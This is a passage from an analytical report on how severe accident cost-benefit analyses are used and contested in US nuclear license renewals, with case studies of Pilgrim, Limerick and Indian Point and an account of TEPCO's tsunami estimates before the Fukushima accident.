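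The analyst converts radiation doses to dollars, adds the costs at the plant itself, and multiplies the results by the accident frequencies. The total over the renewal period is the maximum benefit, the value of a change that would eliminate all severe accident risk. The analyst rejects candidate changes that cost more than this, that do not fit the plant, or that the licensee has already adopted. For each remaining candidate, the analyst reruns or adjusts the PSA as if the change were in place and compares the harm averted with the cost.

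In this example with fictitious numbers, a plant has a CDF of 20 in a million per reactor-year, and 2 in a million of that leads to a large release. A large release exposes the surrounding population to 4 million person-rem (one person-rem is one rem of radiation received by one person). At $5,000 per person-rem, the dose counts as $20 billion of harm, and evacuation, decontamination and lost property add another $20 billion. Every core damage accident, with or without a release, also costs $5 billion at the plant. The expected harm is:

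2/1,000,000 × $40 billion + 20/1,000,000 × $5 billion = $180,000 a year.

At a discount rate of 7 percent a year, the present value of 20 years of harm is about 11 times one year's harm, so the maximum benefit is about $2 million.

The licensee considers a portable generator that would keep the batteries charged during a station blackout. It would lower the CDF by 6 in a million and the frequency of large releases by 0.9 in a million:

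0.9/1,000,000 × $40 billion + 6/1,000,000 × $5 billion = $66,000 a year, or $726,000 over 20 years.

| Candidate | Harm averted over 20 years | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable generator | $726,000 | $500,000 | Cost-beneficial |
| Filter that prevents half of the large releases | $440,000 | $1.2 million | Not cost-beneficial |
| Permanent generator in its own building | At most $2 million | $10 million | Rejected at the first screening |

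The filter would be worth its cost only if the harm outside the plant were at least 2.7 times the estimate. If an intervenor proved that this harm was twice the estimate, the error would be serious, but no entry in the last column would change.

The Nuclear Energy Institute observed that the candidates that pass are mostly new procedures and minor equipment. Expensive construction rarely passes because the accidents it would prevent have low calculated frequencies. An underestimated CDF therefore makes safety improvements look less worthwhile.

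Earthquakes and fires are hard to include in these analyses because the seismic margins method does not produce a core damage frequency, and some licensees had used a fire method designed to overstate risk. The guide tells applicants to explain how they accounted for these hazards.

These analyses also made public some of the changes licensees had made to their PSAs since the plant examinations of the early 1990s, though the public still does not get the working model. Under the guide, an applicant breaks down its current CDF by type of accident and lists the major changes to its model since the original examination, with their effect on the result.

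### What intervenors had to prove

Two advocacy groups challenged the SAMA analysis for McGuire and Catawba, two Duke Energy stations in the Carolinas. They contended that Duke had ignored a published Sandia study of how likely the stations' type of containment was to fail in a severe accident. A licensing board admitted the contention. Duke and the NRC staff then addressed the study in later documents, and in 2002 the Commission ruled that this could make the contention moot. The groups would have to file a new contention to dispute how Duke and the staff had used the study.

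The groups found the omission by comparing two public documents, and they got the discussion they had said was missing. Of the renewal cases covered here, this comes closest to showing an accountability gain, though NRC staff knew about the Sandia study and might have raised it anyway.

Pilgrim Watch, a citizen group, argued that Entergy, the licensee of the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, had underestimated the harm from an accident because of how it modeled the wind, evacuation and economic losses. A board admitted the contention in 2006, but a majority of its members dismissed it the next year without a hearing. In 2010 the Commission revived only the part about wind.

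Entergy's model assumed that a radioactive plume travels in a straight line in whatever direction the wind is blowing when the release begins. Pilgrim Watch wanted a model in which the plume could change direction, and claimed that this could raise the estimated cost of an accident by orders of magnitude, making more SAMAs worth their cost. In July 2011, after reviewing extensive expert evidence, the board found Entergy's approach "reasonable and adequate" and concluded that another model would not materially change which SAMAs were worth their cost.

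The Commission let the board's decision stand in 2012. It accepted that the board could first ask how large an error would change the conclusions, and then whether the alleged flaws in the wind model could plausibly cause an error that large. It was therefore not enough for Pilgrim Watch to prove that a better model existed.

This is a sensible way to avoid arguing over errors that make no difference, but it can miss errors that matter only in combination. Pilgrim Watch complained that the board had barred it from presenting evidence on economic costs alongside its evidence on wind. In the example above, suppose that two separate mistakes each cause the analyst to understate the harm outside the plant by a factor of 1.7. Neither is enough to justify the filter, which needs a factor of 2.7, but together they are:

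1.7 × 1.7 = 2.9.

In the Pilgrim case, the Commission found that Pilgrim Watch's economic claims rested largely on "its own unsupported reasoning and computations". It also said that if the board found the wind model deficient, it might need to re-examine the economic costs. That approach would not have caught two moderate errors, but Pilgrim Watch had not shown that there were two.

Limerick's own renewal led to a dispute over whether one analysis was enough. The plant's owner had studied mitigation in 1989, so the 1996 rule exempted it from doing so again. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that the old study was out of date, partly because licensees of similar plants had since found other improvements worth making. A board agreed to hear part of the challenge in 2012, but the Commission reversed that decision in October. It held that the exemption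 barred challenges on the subject in individual cases, as if the NRC had settled it for all plants. NRDC could only ask for a waiver of the rule, and the Commission denied its request.

NRDC then lost in the federal appeals court in Washington in 2016. Garcia recounts that the court found it reasonable not to require a second analysis because the first had been so extensive.

Although NRDC's contention failed, its point reached the applicant. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Model SLR New and Significant Assessment Approach for SAMA* (2019) reports that NRC staff, at the Commission's direction, asked the applicant why improvements identified at similar plants did not count as new and significant information. The institute now advises applicants for second renewals to check the improvements identified at other plants of the same type. An outsider's comparison of published analyses thus probably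 helped to prompt the regulator's question and change industry practice.

In all three renewals, a board admitted a contention about severe accident mitigation alternatives (SAMA), but the intervenors never won a ruling that a SAMA result was wrong.

### The 2026 appeal

The same Washington court returned to the subject on July 21, 2026. Two advocacy groups, Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club, had challenged the NRC's 2024 update of its generic environmental study for renewals. They argued that the agency had not properly considered how aging equipment and climate change could make severe accidents more likely, and that it therefore could not excuse plants from a second SAMA analysis.

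Garcia, writing for the court, rejected the challenge. The NRC's newer risk estimates were on average about 120 times lower than the upper bounds it had called small in 1996, and the groups had not suggested that aging or storms could increase the risk by that much. The court asked only whether the agency's choices fell within a "broad zone of reasonableness", a standard the Supreme Court had set the year before. In *Court says NRC doesn’t have to factor climate extremes into licensing*, Beyond Nuclear complained that the judges had assessed the quality of the NRC's explanation instead of the risk.

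A margin of 120 is good evidence that the total expected harm is small. It is weaker evidence that no further SAMA is worthwhile, because a modest increase in risk can justify a particular improvement. The filter in the example would be justified if the risk were 2.7 times higher. The court did not examine this difference because it thought the groups' argument about SAMAs depended entirely on their arguments about aging and climate.

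Challengers can still seek a waiver by showing special circumstances at a plant, or in some cases file a contention based on plant-specific evidence. Applicants must also disclose any new and significant information they know of.

### Worthwhile changes that nobody has to make

Entergy identified seven potentially cost-beneficial severe accident mitigation alternatives (SAMAs) in its analysis for Pilgrim. The NRC requires a licensee to make such changes as a condition of renewal only if they concern aging. New York contested how the agency handled this issue at Indian Point.

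The NRC's position follows from the division between its environmental and safety reviews. NEPA requires an agency to study the consequences of a decision but not to choose a particular outcome. The NRC can therefore require changes at renewal only through its safety review, which it limited to aging because it considers its everyday regulation adequate for everything else. By this reasoning, a portable generator for blackouts is unrelated to renewal because it would be as useful in a plant's 20th year as in its 50th.

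The NRC can still order such a change under its ordinary powers if it would increase safety substantially. But the generator in the example lowers the CDF by only 6 in a million, far below the 100 in a million that would clearly count as substantial. The NRC is therefore unlikely to require some changes that are worth more than they cost.

The environmental review ends with a list of potentially worthwhile changes, and the licensee decides which to make. Readers cannot tell from the list alone how many changes the licensee made. In 1996 the Commission predicted that SAMA analyses would not find major design changes worth their cost, and the Nuclear Energy Institute reports that the agency's experience has confirmed this.

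### Screening for second renewals

When a licensee applies to extend a plant's operation from 60 to 80 years, the plant has normally already had a SAMA analysis. The licensee then needs only to determine whether anything it has learned since is both new and significant. Much will be new, including the nearby population, property values and often the PSA itself, so the industry's method depends on how it defines "significant".

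The licensee lists the improvements from its earlier SAMA analysis that it has not made and adds applicable ones from similar plants. It then estimates how much each would reduce the maximum benefit, the dollar value of all the plant's severe accident risk. The assessment stops if no improvement would reduce it by at least 50 percent. Otherwise, the licensee makes a more detailed estimate for any that would, and compares benefit with cost only for those that still reach 50 percent. It has to supplement the earlier analysis only if an improvement's benefit exceeds its cost.

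The portable generator would not get that far:

$726,000 ÷ $1,980,000 = 37 percent.

It would save $226,000 more than it cost, but the licensee would drop it without calculating that.

The Nuclear Energy Institute took the 50 percent threshold from Limerick's renewal, where the NRC had accepted it. In that case, the NRC said that new information may be significant if a cost-beneficial SAMA would "substantially reduce" risk, but gave no number. The guide also cites standards under which a component is significant if it contributes more than 0.5 percent of a plant's risk, which is one hundredth of the 50 percent threshold, or if its failure would at least double that risk. When a plant's risk comes from many kinds of accident, a single change is unlikely to halve it, so the method will seldom lead to a new analysis.

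### The rules proposed in 2026

The NRC is rewriting its hearing and environmental procedures in response to a May 2025 executive order and recent legislation. In March 2026 it proposed to speed up contested hearings, including those on renewals. Nuclear News' *NRC looks to streamline hearing timelines under new rule* (2026) reports that boards would start hearings as soon as possible after admitting a challenge and resolve them within a few months. The parties would have to exchange less evidence. At Pilgrim, the Commission ruled on the SAMA contention in 2012, more than five years after it was admitted. A shorter process would avoid such a delay but leave a citizen group less time to find an expert who can run a model like MACCS2.

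On July 7 the NRC published a broader proposal, *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*. It would limit environmental reviews mostly to radiological effects and end the routine publication of draft environmental impact statements for comment. It would also create categorical exclusions for license renewals. These exempt a type of decision from detailed environmental review because such decisions normally have no significant effect.

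The proposal does not list the SAMA requirement among the renewal provisions it would delete, and severe accidents are a radiological effect, so the requirement would formally remain. The exclusions could matter more, because an applicant that qualified for one could submit a justification instead of the environmental report that contains the SAMA analysis. Unless the exclusion required the analysis, the applicant could presumably omit it. Intervenors would also need a waiver to challenge an exclusion written into the regulations.

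The change would have little immediate effect on first severe accident mitigation alternatives (SAMA) analyses, because only nine operating reactors had not renewed their licenses by the end of 2024. For the other reactors, the change would mainly affect the duty to look for new and significant information.

The environmental proposal does not appear to be final. The comment period ended on August 21, the day the agency received *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026) from Washington, California and other states. On October 22, the NRC described a different rule, about test data from government reactor projects, as the first major change to its reactor regulations completed under the executive order (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). The NRC (2026) did complete two environmental rules in April, one updating its existing exclusions and one about new reactors, but in July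 it was still proposing the exclusions for renewals. The October statement is weaker evidence about the March proposal, which concerns hearing procedure and whose status is less clear.

In *NRC Proposes Sweeping NEPA Overhaul*, a law firm's advice to applicants, Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026) say opponents are likely to sue if the agency adopts the July proposal as written. Lawyers at another firm, quoted in Power Magazine's *NRC Targets Faster Nuclear Licensing With NEPA Streamlining Proposal*, thought such a large change might "give lower courts pause". The July 21 ruling, issued two weeks after the proposal, suggests at least one court will defer heavily to the NRC on accident risk. But that case concerned a detailed study of severe accidents, and a decision to exclude whole renewals from review would raise a different question.

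Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* reports that the NRC has separately proposed renewals of 40 years instead of 20. In a SAMA calculation with a 7 percent discount rate, the longer period would raise the value of the harm averted by only about a quarter, because discounting gives distant years little weight. Longer renewals would also halve the number of renewal proceedings in which outsiders could contest the figures.

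## The Indian Point license renewal and the missing 1984 report

Entergy, which by then owned both working reactors at Indian Point, applied in April 2007 to renew their licenses for 20 years. More than 17 million people lived within 50 miles of the station, and the risk to New York City had already been an issue in the hearing of 1982 and 1983. New York State joined the renewal case in November 2007. One of its contentions, which became NYS-12C, concerned Entergy's analysis of severe accident mitigation alternatives (SAMAs), the plant changes whose costs and benefits an applicant weighs. New York argued that Entergy had understated the time and cost of decontaminating the area after an accident. If so, Entergy had also undervalued the changes that could prevent one.

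The case took more than eight years. The State of New York's *Petition for Review of Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Decision LBP-13-13* (2014) sets out the dispute. It is one party's brief, but it quotes the witnesses and the licensing board at length.

### Two inputs for a dense city

Entergy calculated the consequences of an accident with the usual computer program, MACCS2. For land other than farmland, the user has to enter how long decontamination takes and what it costs per resident. Entergy entered 60 days and $5,184 a person for light decontamination, which cuts the radiation dose to a third, and 120 days and $13,824 a person for heavy decontamination, which cuts it to a fifteenth.

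A higher cost per person directly raises the cost of an accident, and a longer cleanup raises it because people and businesses lose the use of their property for longer. When New York's experts changed only the cleanup times, to one year for light cleanup and two years for heavy cleanup, the expected economic cost outside the plant more than doubled. When they also changed other inputs, it rose by a factor of up to 7.

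The worst accidents account for most of this cost. For Unit 2, Entergy calculated that an early and very large release would cause $205 billion of economic damage and would happen 0.65 times in a million reactor-years:

$205 billion × 0.65/1,000,000 = $133,000 a year.

This category made up more than 60 percent of the expected economic cost at Unit 2, and the four most severe of Entergy's eight categories made up more than 90 percent. François Lemay, the reactor physicist who testified for New York, argued that the inputs therefore had to suit severe accidents, since an error about mild ones would hardly affect the total.

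A cost per resident is also hard to apply to a city. At Entergy's rate, heavy decontamination would cost about $55,000 for a family of four and $2.8 million for a tower with 200 residents. The actual cost per person could be lower in the tower, where residents share one roof and a short stretch of street, or higher, because high-rises are difficult to clean. Lemay thought cost might scale with population in areas of individual houses, but not among New York's large buildings. His firm, International Safety Research, estimated the cost by area for the local mix of buildings and then divided it by the population. All four data sources it used gave a higher cost per person than Entergy's.

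### Tracing the values to their source

Entergy took its values from Sample Problem A, one of 14 sets of example inputs that come with MACCS2, and adjusted the costs for inflation. It did not derive values for New York. The examples let users check that the program is running properly. David Chanin, one of the program's developers, wrote that his team had avoided the term "default value" to remind users that they were responsible for choosing suitable inputs.

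New York's team traced the costs through a series of government reports. Sample Problem A came from *Severe Accident Risks*, the NRC's study of five plants, and its inputs had been prepared mainly for Surry in rural Virginia. A companion volume cited a 1984 Sandia report co-written by Norman Rasmussen of the Reactor Safety Study. That report took its costs from a review by two Sandia researchers, Ostmeyer and Runkle, and listed the review as "to be published".

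Neither Entergy nor NRC staff could produce that review, and there is no sign that Sandia ever published it. According to *Indian Point and a Victory for Sound Science at the NRC* (Lyman, 2016), all other renewal applicants had used the same values, adjusted for inflation. New York was the first intervenor to question where they came from.

Without the review, nobody could tell what kind of contamination the costs were for. NRC witnesses first told the board that the figures concerned reactor accidents, in which cesium is the main contaminant. Lemay then pointed to a reviewer's old comment that the costs might come from desert test sites. One of the NRC witnesses agreed that this suggested plutonium and said he could not trace the origin of the figures.

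New York's estimates had a similar weakness, because one of its four sources described tests that scattered plutonium and another dealt with radiological weapons. But the other parties could read those sources and dispute them. Lemay's firm revised its calculations in response to comments from Entergy and NRC staff, and its cost estimates were still higher than Entergy's.

The decontamination times had a published source, the 1984 Sandia report, but its assumptions did not fit the area. Lemay's firm calculated that decontaminating the area in 90 days, the report's average, would take 1.5 million workers, and that doing it in a year would still take 363,000.

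### The access and expertise New York needed

The 1982 study used a proprietary program to calculate accident consequences, but MACCS2 was available to outsiders, and New York's experts also had Entergy's input and output files.

With those files, Lemay could compare Entergy's assumed releases with the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi. In one of Entergy's categories, six to ten times as much radioactive cesium escaped as at Fukushima, and in two others about the same amount escaped. Entergy had allowed 60 days for decontamination, but in the less contaminated outskirts of the Fukushima area, full-scale decontamination did not begin until a year after the accident.

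The hearing rules required NRC staff to disclose relevant documents, but New York found two important ones itself. One was a 1990 NRC-commissioned study of decontamination costs around Indian Point that did not use the usual values. The other was an internal research plan that New York's lawyers discovered in September 2012, a month before the hearing. In it, NRC staff wrote that the "pedigree of some of those input values is not known".

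Few citizen groups could match New York's resources. The state submitted 110 exhibits on this contention alone, and witnesses testified over two days. The NRC staff's witnesses included the Sandia scientist who led the development of MACCS2 for the agency.

### The board's ruling and the Commission's reversal

In November 2013 the board ruled for Entergy and NRC staff. It agreed with New York that the source of the costs was missing and that this made them hard to scrutinize. But it accepted the costs as reasonable because specialists had reviewed later documents that used them. New York replied that none of those documents contained a review of the costs themselves.

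The board also held that multiplying a cost per person by the local population made the result specific to the site. It considered the decontamination times reasonable as an average over all the accidents Entergy had modeled. The argument about averages is weak, because the mild accidents contribute so little to the cost that the relevant cleanup times are those for the large releases.

Entergy had a better legal argument. The National Environmental Policy Act requires a reasonable analysis, not the best possible one, and the NRC had accepted the same inputs at other plants. In its *Comment on FR Doc# 2015-32777* (2016), Entergy cited an earlier Commission decision that an analysis is not unreasonable just because alternative inputs exist.

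New York asked the board to reconsider in December 2013, pointing out that NRC staff had themselves used 365 days in a study of an accident at a spent fuel pool. The board refused, and New York appealed to the Commission. The commissioners unanimously reversed the board on May 4, 2016, in decision CLI-16-07. The state attorney general's announcement, which Long Island Exchange reprinted as *A.G. Schneiderman Applauds Major Decision by Federal NRC Commissioners to Require Re-Analysis*, quotes them as finding "obvious material factual errors" in the board's ruling. According to Lyman, they faulted the board for accepting the values without the original analysis or other evidence that the values were sound.

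New York asked for a new analysis with up-to-date inputs specific to Indian Point, but the Commission required NRC staff only to test whether different inputs would change the conclusions.

The decision still meets the standard for an accountability gain, because an outsider found the flaw by examining published results and their sources, and Entergy and NRC staff defended the values until the Commission overruled them.

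### The reanalysis of 2017

In September 2016, NRC staff asked Entergy to assume that heavy decontamination would take 365 days and cost $100,000 per person, the highest values MACCS2 accepts. The new time was about three times what Entergy had used, and the new cost about seven times. But 365 days was still well below the 2 to 30 years that New York's experts thought realistic.

Entergy also had to correct its property values, which it had left in 1997 dollars while adjusting decontamination costs for inflation. This correction, with an allowance for lost business, raised the value per resident from about $209,000 to $247,000.

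Entergy's *Updated Response to Request for Additional Information* (2017) gives the effects, compared with its previous analysis from 2009:

| Inputs changed | Expected economic cost outside the plant | Expected radiation dose to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Property values | Up 9 to 10 percent | Almost unchanged |
| Property values, heavy decontamination time and cost | Up 126 to 133 percent | Up 11 to 12 percent |
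| The same, with particles settling more slowly | Up 82 to 91 percent | Up 7 to 10 percent |

Entergy proposed the change in the last row. A recent NRC study had found that radioactive particles settle out of the air at about a third of the speed Entergy had assumed, and using the slower speed lowers the calculated cost.

Entergy first reported its results on February 1, 2017, assuming a 20-year renewal. It had agreed three weeks earlier to close the plant, so on March 31 it reported again, assuming renewed terms of 11 years at Unit 2 and 10 years at Unit 3. The figures in the table did not change, because Entergy kept the same accident calculations and only counted the benefits over fewer years. At a 7 percent discount rate, the shorter terms would reduce the value of a plant change by about 29 percent at Unit 2 and 33 percent at Unit 3.

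A portable battery charger for Unit 2 shows the effect. In Entergy's *License Renewal Application* (2013), the company estimated that the charger would cost $2.14 million and, with an allowance for uncertainty, be worth $2.86 million over 20 years. Over 11 years it would be worth:

$2.86 million × 0.71 = $2.03 million.

None of Entergy's March tests found new cost-beneficial SAMAs, and the charger and one other change were no longer on the list. Any changes the February analysis might have added were also not cost-beneficial by March. The March results therefore do not show whether higher decontamination inputs would have justified more changes over the 20 years Entergy originally requested.

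Entergy's method also made additions unlikely. In 2009 it had multiplied the benefits by an allowance for uncertainty about accident frequency, about 2.1 at Unit 2, and listed any change that passed. It left this allowance out when it tested the higher decontamination inputs. Even for a change whose whole benefit came from avoiding economic damage outside the plant, the new inputs and the shorter term would together raise the benefit by a factor of only about:

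2.33 × 0.71 = 1.65.

Any change worth its cost at 1.65 times the original benefit would already have passed at 2.1 times. Entergy argued that the two tests addressed separate uncertainties and that the NRC had accepted this approach at another plant. But, as in the Pilgrim case, testing errors one at a time cannot show their combined effect.

### New York's other contentions

Another New York contention had already led Entergy to correct its analysis. After the contention was filed, NRC staff asked Sandia to review Entergy's work, and Sandia's reviewers noticed a probable error in the wind data. Entergy had averaged the wind directions incorrectly. Correcting this raised the estimated benefit of every SAMA. Entergy's revised analysis of December 2009, which also included some new cost estimates, added six potentially cost-beneficial changes, for a total of 22. This was also an accountability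 gain, because an outsider's challenge prompted the review that found the error.

New York then argued that the NRC should either require the most worthwhile changes or explain why not. In July 2011 the board agreed and ruled that the NRC could not renew the licenses until it had done so or had reviewed Entergy's completed cost estimates. Entergy completed the estimates in 2013 and concluded that six of the 22 changes would cost more than they were worth. The company had made or decided to make four others and deferred the remaining 12, partly because work the NRC had ordered after Fukushima might make some of them unnecessary. One of the deferred changes, a flood alarm for a room of electrical switchgear at Unit 2, would have cost $457,000 and averted an estimated $5.6 million of harm.

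The four adopted changes are weak evidence that the litigation made the plant safer. Two of them, devices for closing a steam safety valve that sticks open, came from a question by NRC staff, and Entergy had said in 2007 that it would refine its cost estimates anyway. In June 2016, a month after New York won on decontamination, the Commission ruled that it did not have to impose any particular SAMA in the renewal.

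### Why the plant closed

Entergy, New York State and Riverkeeper, an environmental group, signed the *Indian Point Agreement* on January 9, 2017. Entergy agreed to close Unit 2 by April 30, 2020, and Unit 3 by April 30, 2021, with possible extensions to 2024 and 2025. It closed both without using the extensions.

The company attributed the closure to falling revenue and rising operating costs, according to RadWaste Monitor. World Nuclear News' *NRC calls for re-evaluation of Indian Point data* reports that New York was planning financial support for struggling upstate nuclear plants but not for Indian Point.

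New York also had a stronger legal tool than its contentions. Entergy needed a water quality certificate from the state's environmental department to renew the licenses (Synapse, 2014). In 2003 the department had also drafted a permit that would have required the plant to take in less cooling water.

NYS-12C could not have closed the plant on its own. Both reactors could keep running on their old licenses while the case continued, and a complete victory would only have lengthened the list of optional changes. Entergy's engineers finished the new consequence calculations on January 4, five days before the settlement, but the company did not submit them to the NRC until February. Their publication therefore played no part in the agreement.

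The contention may still have added to the cost and uncertainty of seeking renewal. Governor Andrew Cuomo, who had long wanted the plant closed, cited the Commission's decision to support his position. But other disputes were also prolonging the case. In July 2016, the licensing board scheduled filings on other contentions through March 2017. Utility Dive reports that the state also lost a dispute in April 2016, when the board rejected a request for leak tests every ten years. Market conditions and the state's power over the water certificate are more likely explanations for the closure than any one contention.

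### What later applicants did

Lyman hoped the Commission's decision would lead applicants and NRC staff to use more realistic inputs. The staff did ask several other applicants to test higher values, including Exelon, which owns the LaSalle plant in Illinois. When Exelon also used 365 days and $100,000 a person, LaSalle's expected economic cost rose 54 percent, according to Entergy's account of the NRC's review. The increase at Indian Point was more than twice as large, which supports New York's argument that these inputs matter more near a big city.

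The NRC published its final environmental review for LaSalle in August 2016, three months after the Commission's decision. New York's challenge led Exelon to run an additional test with the higher values, but Exelon kept the familiar values in its main analysis. NRC staff accepted the result because Exelon had already allowed for a 214 percent increase to cover uncertainty about accident frequency, which was much larger than 54 percent.

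## Tsunami risk estimates at Fukushima Daiichi before 2011

New York State could challenge Entergy's cleanup figures because it had the input files and a licensing board had to rule on its objections. At Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast, nobody outside the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had both the data behind its tsunami estimates and the right to a ruling on objections. TEPCO engineers published a paper on tsunami probability in 2006, but no authority was required to act on it. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could rise far above the height the plant was designed to withstand, but did not disclose the result.

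On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the site. TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* puts the flood level at 14 to 15 meters above the plant's reference level around most of the seaward side of the main buildings. Units 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 meters high, and their power equipment was on the ground floors and in the basements. TEPCO had not protected these buildings against a wave higher than the ground they stood on. The buildings lost power, and the accident followed.

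Much of what happened inside TEPCO is known from a lawsuit that shareholders brought against its former executives. The Tokyo High Court's June 2025 judgment, available from the Courts of Japan, describes the meetings, slides and calculations in detail.

### Safety assessments that left out the sea

Japanese utilities carried out PSAs from the 1990s and published the results in their accident management reports. These PSAs covered faults that start inside the plant, and the core damage frequencies (CDFs) were typically around 1 in a million per reactor-year or lower. The published results did not include the additional risk from earthquakes or tsunamis.

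Japanese power companies chose a design tsunami for each plant and checked that the plant could withstand it. From 2002 they used a method developed by a Japan Society of Civil Engineers committee. Of the committee's 29 members, 17 worked for power companies, their affiliates or contractors. The method assumed no earthquake source in the deep trench off Fukushima. TEPCO used it to set Fukushima Daiichi's design tsunami height at 5.7 meters.

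Five months after the society issued its method, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body, published a different view. It concluded that a magnitude 8 tsunami earthquake, a type that raises a larger wave than its shaking would suggest, could happen anywhere along the trench between northern Japan and the Tokyo area. Three had happened in 400 years, so the expected number in 30 years was:

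3/400 × 30 = 0.225.

That means about a 20 percent chance of at least one. For a single 200-kilometer stretch, such as the one off Fukushima, the Headquarters estimated about 6 percent, or roughly 1 in 500 a year.

Disaster officials at the Cabinet Office would have preferred not to publish the assessment, because they thought the evidence was too weak to justify heavy spending on defenses. They settled for a warning in the preface about its limits.

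In August 2002 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), then the regulator, asked TEPCO to calculate the wave such an earthquake would cause. A TEPCO engineer resisted for about 40 minutes. He later told NISA that TEPCO would address the assessment in its research on tsunami probabilities. NISA did not object, and the High Court found no later instruction from it based on the assessment. The probability research thus began partly as an alternative to the calculation NISA had requested.

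### The 2006 paper

TEPCO's engineering affiliate delivered a first analysis of the plant in December 2004. It used a logic tree, in which analysts weight competing hypotheses and average the results. The affiliate split the weight equally between the Headquarters' view and the view that tsunami earthquakes would recur only where they had happened before. It estimated that a wave would reach 10 meters at Unit 4 slightly less often than once every 100,000 years.

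That figure is low compared with the Headquarters' earthquake frequency. With a weight of one half, a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima would happen about once in 1,000 years:

1/500 × 1/2 = 1/1,000.

If the analysts used a similar frequency, they must have assumed that at most about 1 in 100 of these earthquakes would send a 10-meter wave to Unit 4. An outsider with the full analysis could have asked them to justify that assumption.

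In May 2006, Annaka, Satake and colleagues described the logic tree method, with examples for Japan, at a Japanese scientific meeting in *Probabilistic tsunami hazard analysis based on logic-tree approach*. Takeda, Annaka and colleagues, who worked for TEPCO and its affiliate, presented the method at a conference in Miami that July in *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan*. They acknowledged that a tsunami could exceed whatever design height a company chose.

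Takeda and colleagues had completed only one of the three steps in a tsunami PSA. The other two are estimating how likely buildings and equipment are to fail in a flood and tracing the accident sequences that follow. They noted that methods for both were still in development, so they could not give a core damage frequency (CDF). In a timeline released in August 2011, TEPCO described the work as a trial analysis.

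A reader of the paper could have asked TEPCO what it would do about a wave above the design height, but the company did not have to answer. In an American licensing hearing, an intervenor could have cited the paper in a contention, as the parties at Indian Point had challenged the owners' PSA. NISA could have demanded an answer, but it had already agreed to leave the matter to research. There is no sign that the paper led to a change at the plant.

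A licensing board might not have ordered changes based on these estimates either. Under the 2004 analysis, tsunamis would have added slightly less than 10 in a million to the CDF even if every wave of 10 meters or more had caused core damage. That is about a tenth of the American guideline for a whole plant, but several times the CDFs that Japanese utilities typically published. An outsider who knew both the tsunami estimate and the published CDFs could have shown that the published PSAs might omit the largest risk.

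### The calculation of 15.7 meters

In September 2006 the government revised its earthquake safety guide to cover tsunamis explicitly, and NISA told utilities to recheck their plants against it. TEPCO's engineers expected that they would have to use the Headquarters' assessment, because one of the experts who would review their work strongly supported it. In January 2008 they commissioned a calculation of the tsunami that an earthquake like the 1896 one off northern Japan would cause if it occurred at the trench off Fukushima.

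The estimated water height was 15.7 meters at the southern end of the site, enough to flood the ground around Units 1 to 4 to a depth of 5.7 meters. Directly in front of those units, it was only 9.3 meters. Press reports that give the result as 10 meters may refer to the 10.2 meters estimated in front of Units 5 and 6.

On June 10, 2008, the engineers spent at least an hour and a half presenting the results to the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division. A wall alone would have to rise about 10 meters above the 10-meter-high ground to keep the water out. With an offshore breakwater, a 3-meter wall might be enough. The engineers also warned in their slides that showing the current results to outside experts carried a risk.

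That summer the executive decided to ask the civil engineers' society to study the earthquake source first, which would take about three years. In the meantime, TEPCO would use the older method for NISA's review. When TEPCO explained this to other utilities, staff at Japan Atomic Power, which owned the Tokai No. 2 plant, asked among themselves whether the delay was acceptable. Their company accepted TEPCO's approach, but that December it began its own work at Tokai, including an embankment and flood doors. It finished the work in September 2009. The High Court considered the waterproofing inadequate.

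At a TEPCO meeting in February 2009, a manager mentioned that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 meters was possible. The employee taking the minutes wrote "problem" and "can't release" next to the entry on tsunamis. The High Court interpreted these notes to mean that the assumptions were unsettled and that the company should not yet publish a figure.

That September, TEPCO told a NISA official orally that waves above 6 meters could hit the plant, according to *TEPCO warned of big tsunami 4 days prior to March 11*. The official did not ask for protective measures. On March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami, TEPCO gave NISA the 2008 result in writing, and a NISA office director told the company to report soon and take appropriate measures.

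Intervenors could not have based a contention on a calculation they did not know existed. NISA's review was the forum most likely to have forced a response, and it had already had some effect, because the engineers ordered the calculation in expectation of questions from its experts. But TEPCO had left tsunamis for the final reports, which were delayed. In June 2008 the company planned to submit them a year later. By February 2009 it expected to finish them unit by unit between April 2010 and November 2012.

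### The defense that the estimates were too uncertain

After Japanese media reported the 2008 calculation, a TEPCO spokesman said the company had made it by "assuming severe conditions without reasonable wave source models", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*. The company had placed the wave source where it would affect the plant most, although no such earthquake was known to have happened there.

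The Headquarters had graded its confidence in the location and probability of these earthquakes as C on a scale from A to D. In a 2004 survey, six seismologists gave an average weight of 60 percent to the view that such earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench. In a revised survey in 2008, eight seismologists together gave that view 67.5 percent, but 28.75 points of that went to a version in which earthquakes in the south, including off Fukushima, would be weaker.

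The specialists disagreed, but on average they thought it more likely than not that a tsunami earthquake could happen off Fukushima, so their answers were a poor reason to dismiss the risk. TEPCO ordered a second probability analysis in November 2009 and received it in late March 2011, after the accident. It gave much higher frequencies than the first.

| Estimate | Result | Who had it before the accident |
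|---|---|---|
| Headquarters' assessment, 2002 | Tsunami earthquake in a given stretch of the trench: about 6 percent in 30 years | The public |
| First probability analysis, 2004 | 10-meter wave at Unit 4: just under 10 in a million a year | TEPCO |
| Wave calculation, 2008 | 15.7 meters at the south of the site | TEPCO, and NISA from March 7, 2011 |
| Second probability analysis, 2011 | 10-meter wave at Unit 4: just under 100 in a million a year | Nobody |

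The High Court warned against comparing wave frequencies directly with targets for CDF, because the later steps of a PSA can only lower the frequency. At Fukushima Daiichi they might not have lowered it much, since the court also found that a wave about a meter above the ground could have knocked out all power at Units 1 to 4. By the second analysis, tsunamis alone could therefore have accounted for much of the CDF allowed under a guideline of 100 in a million.

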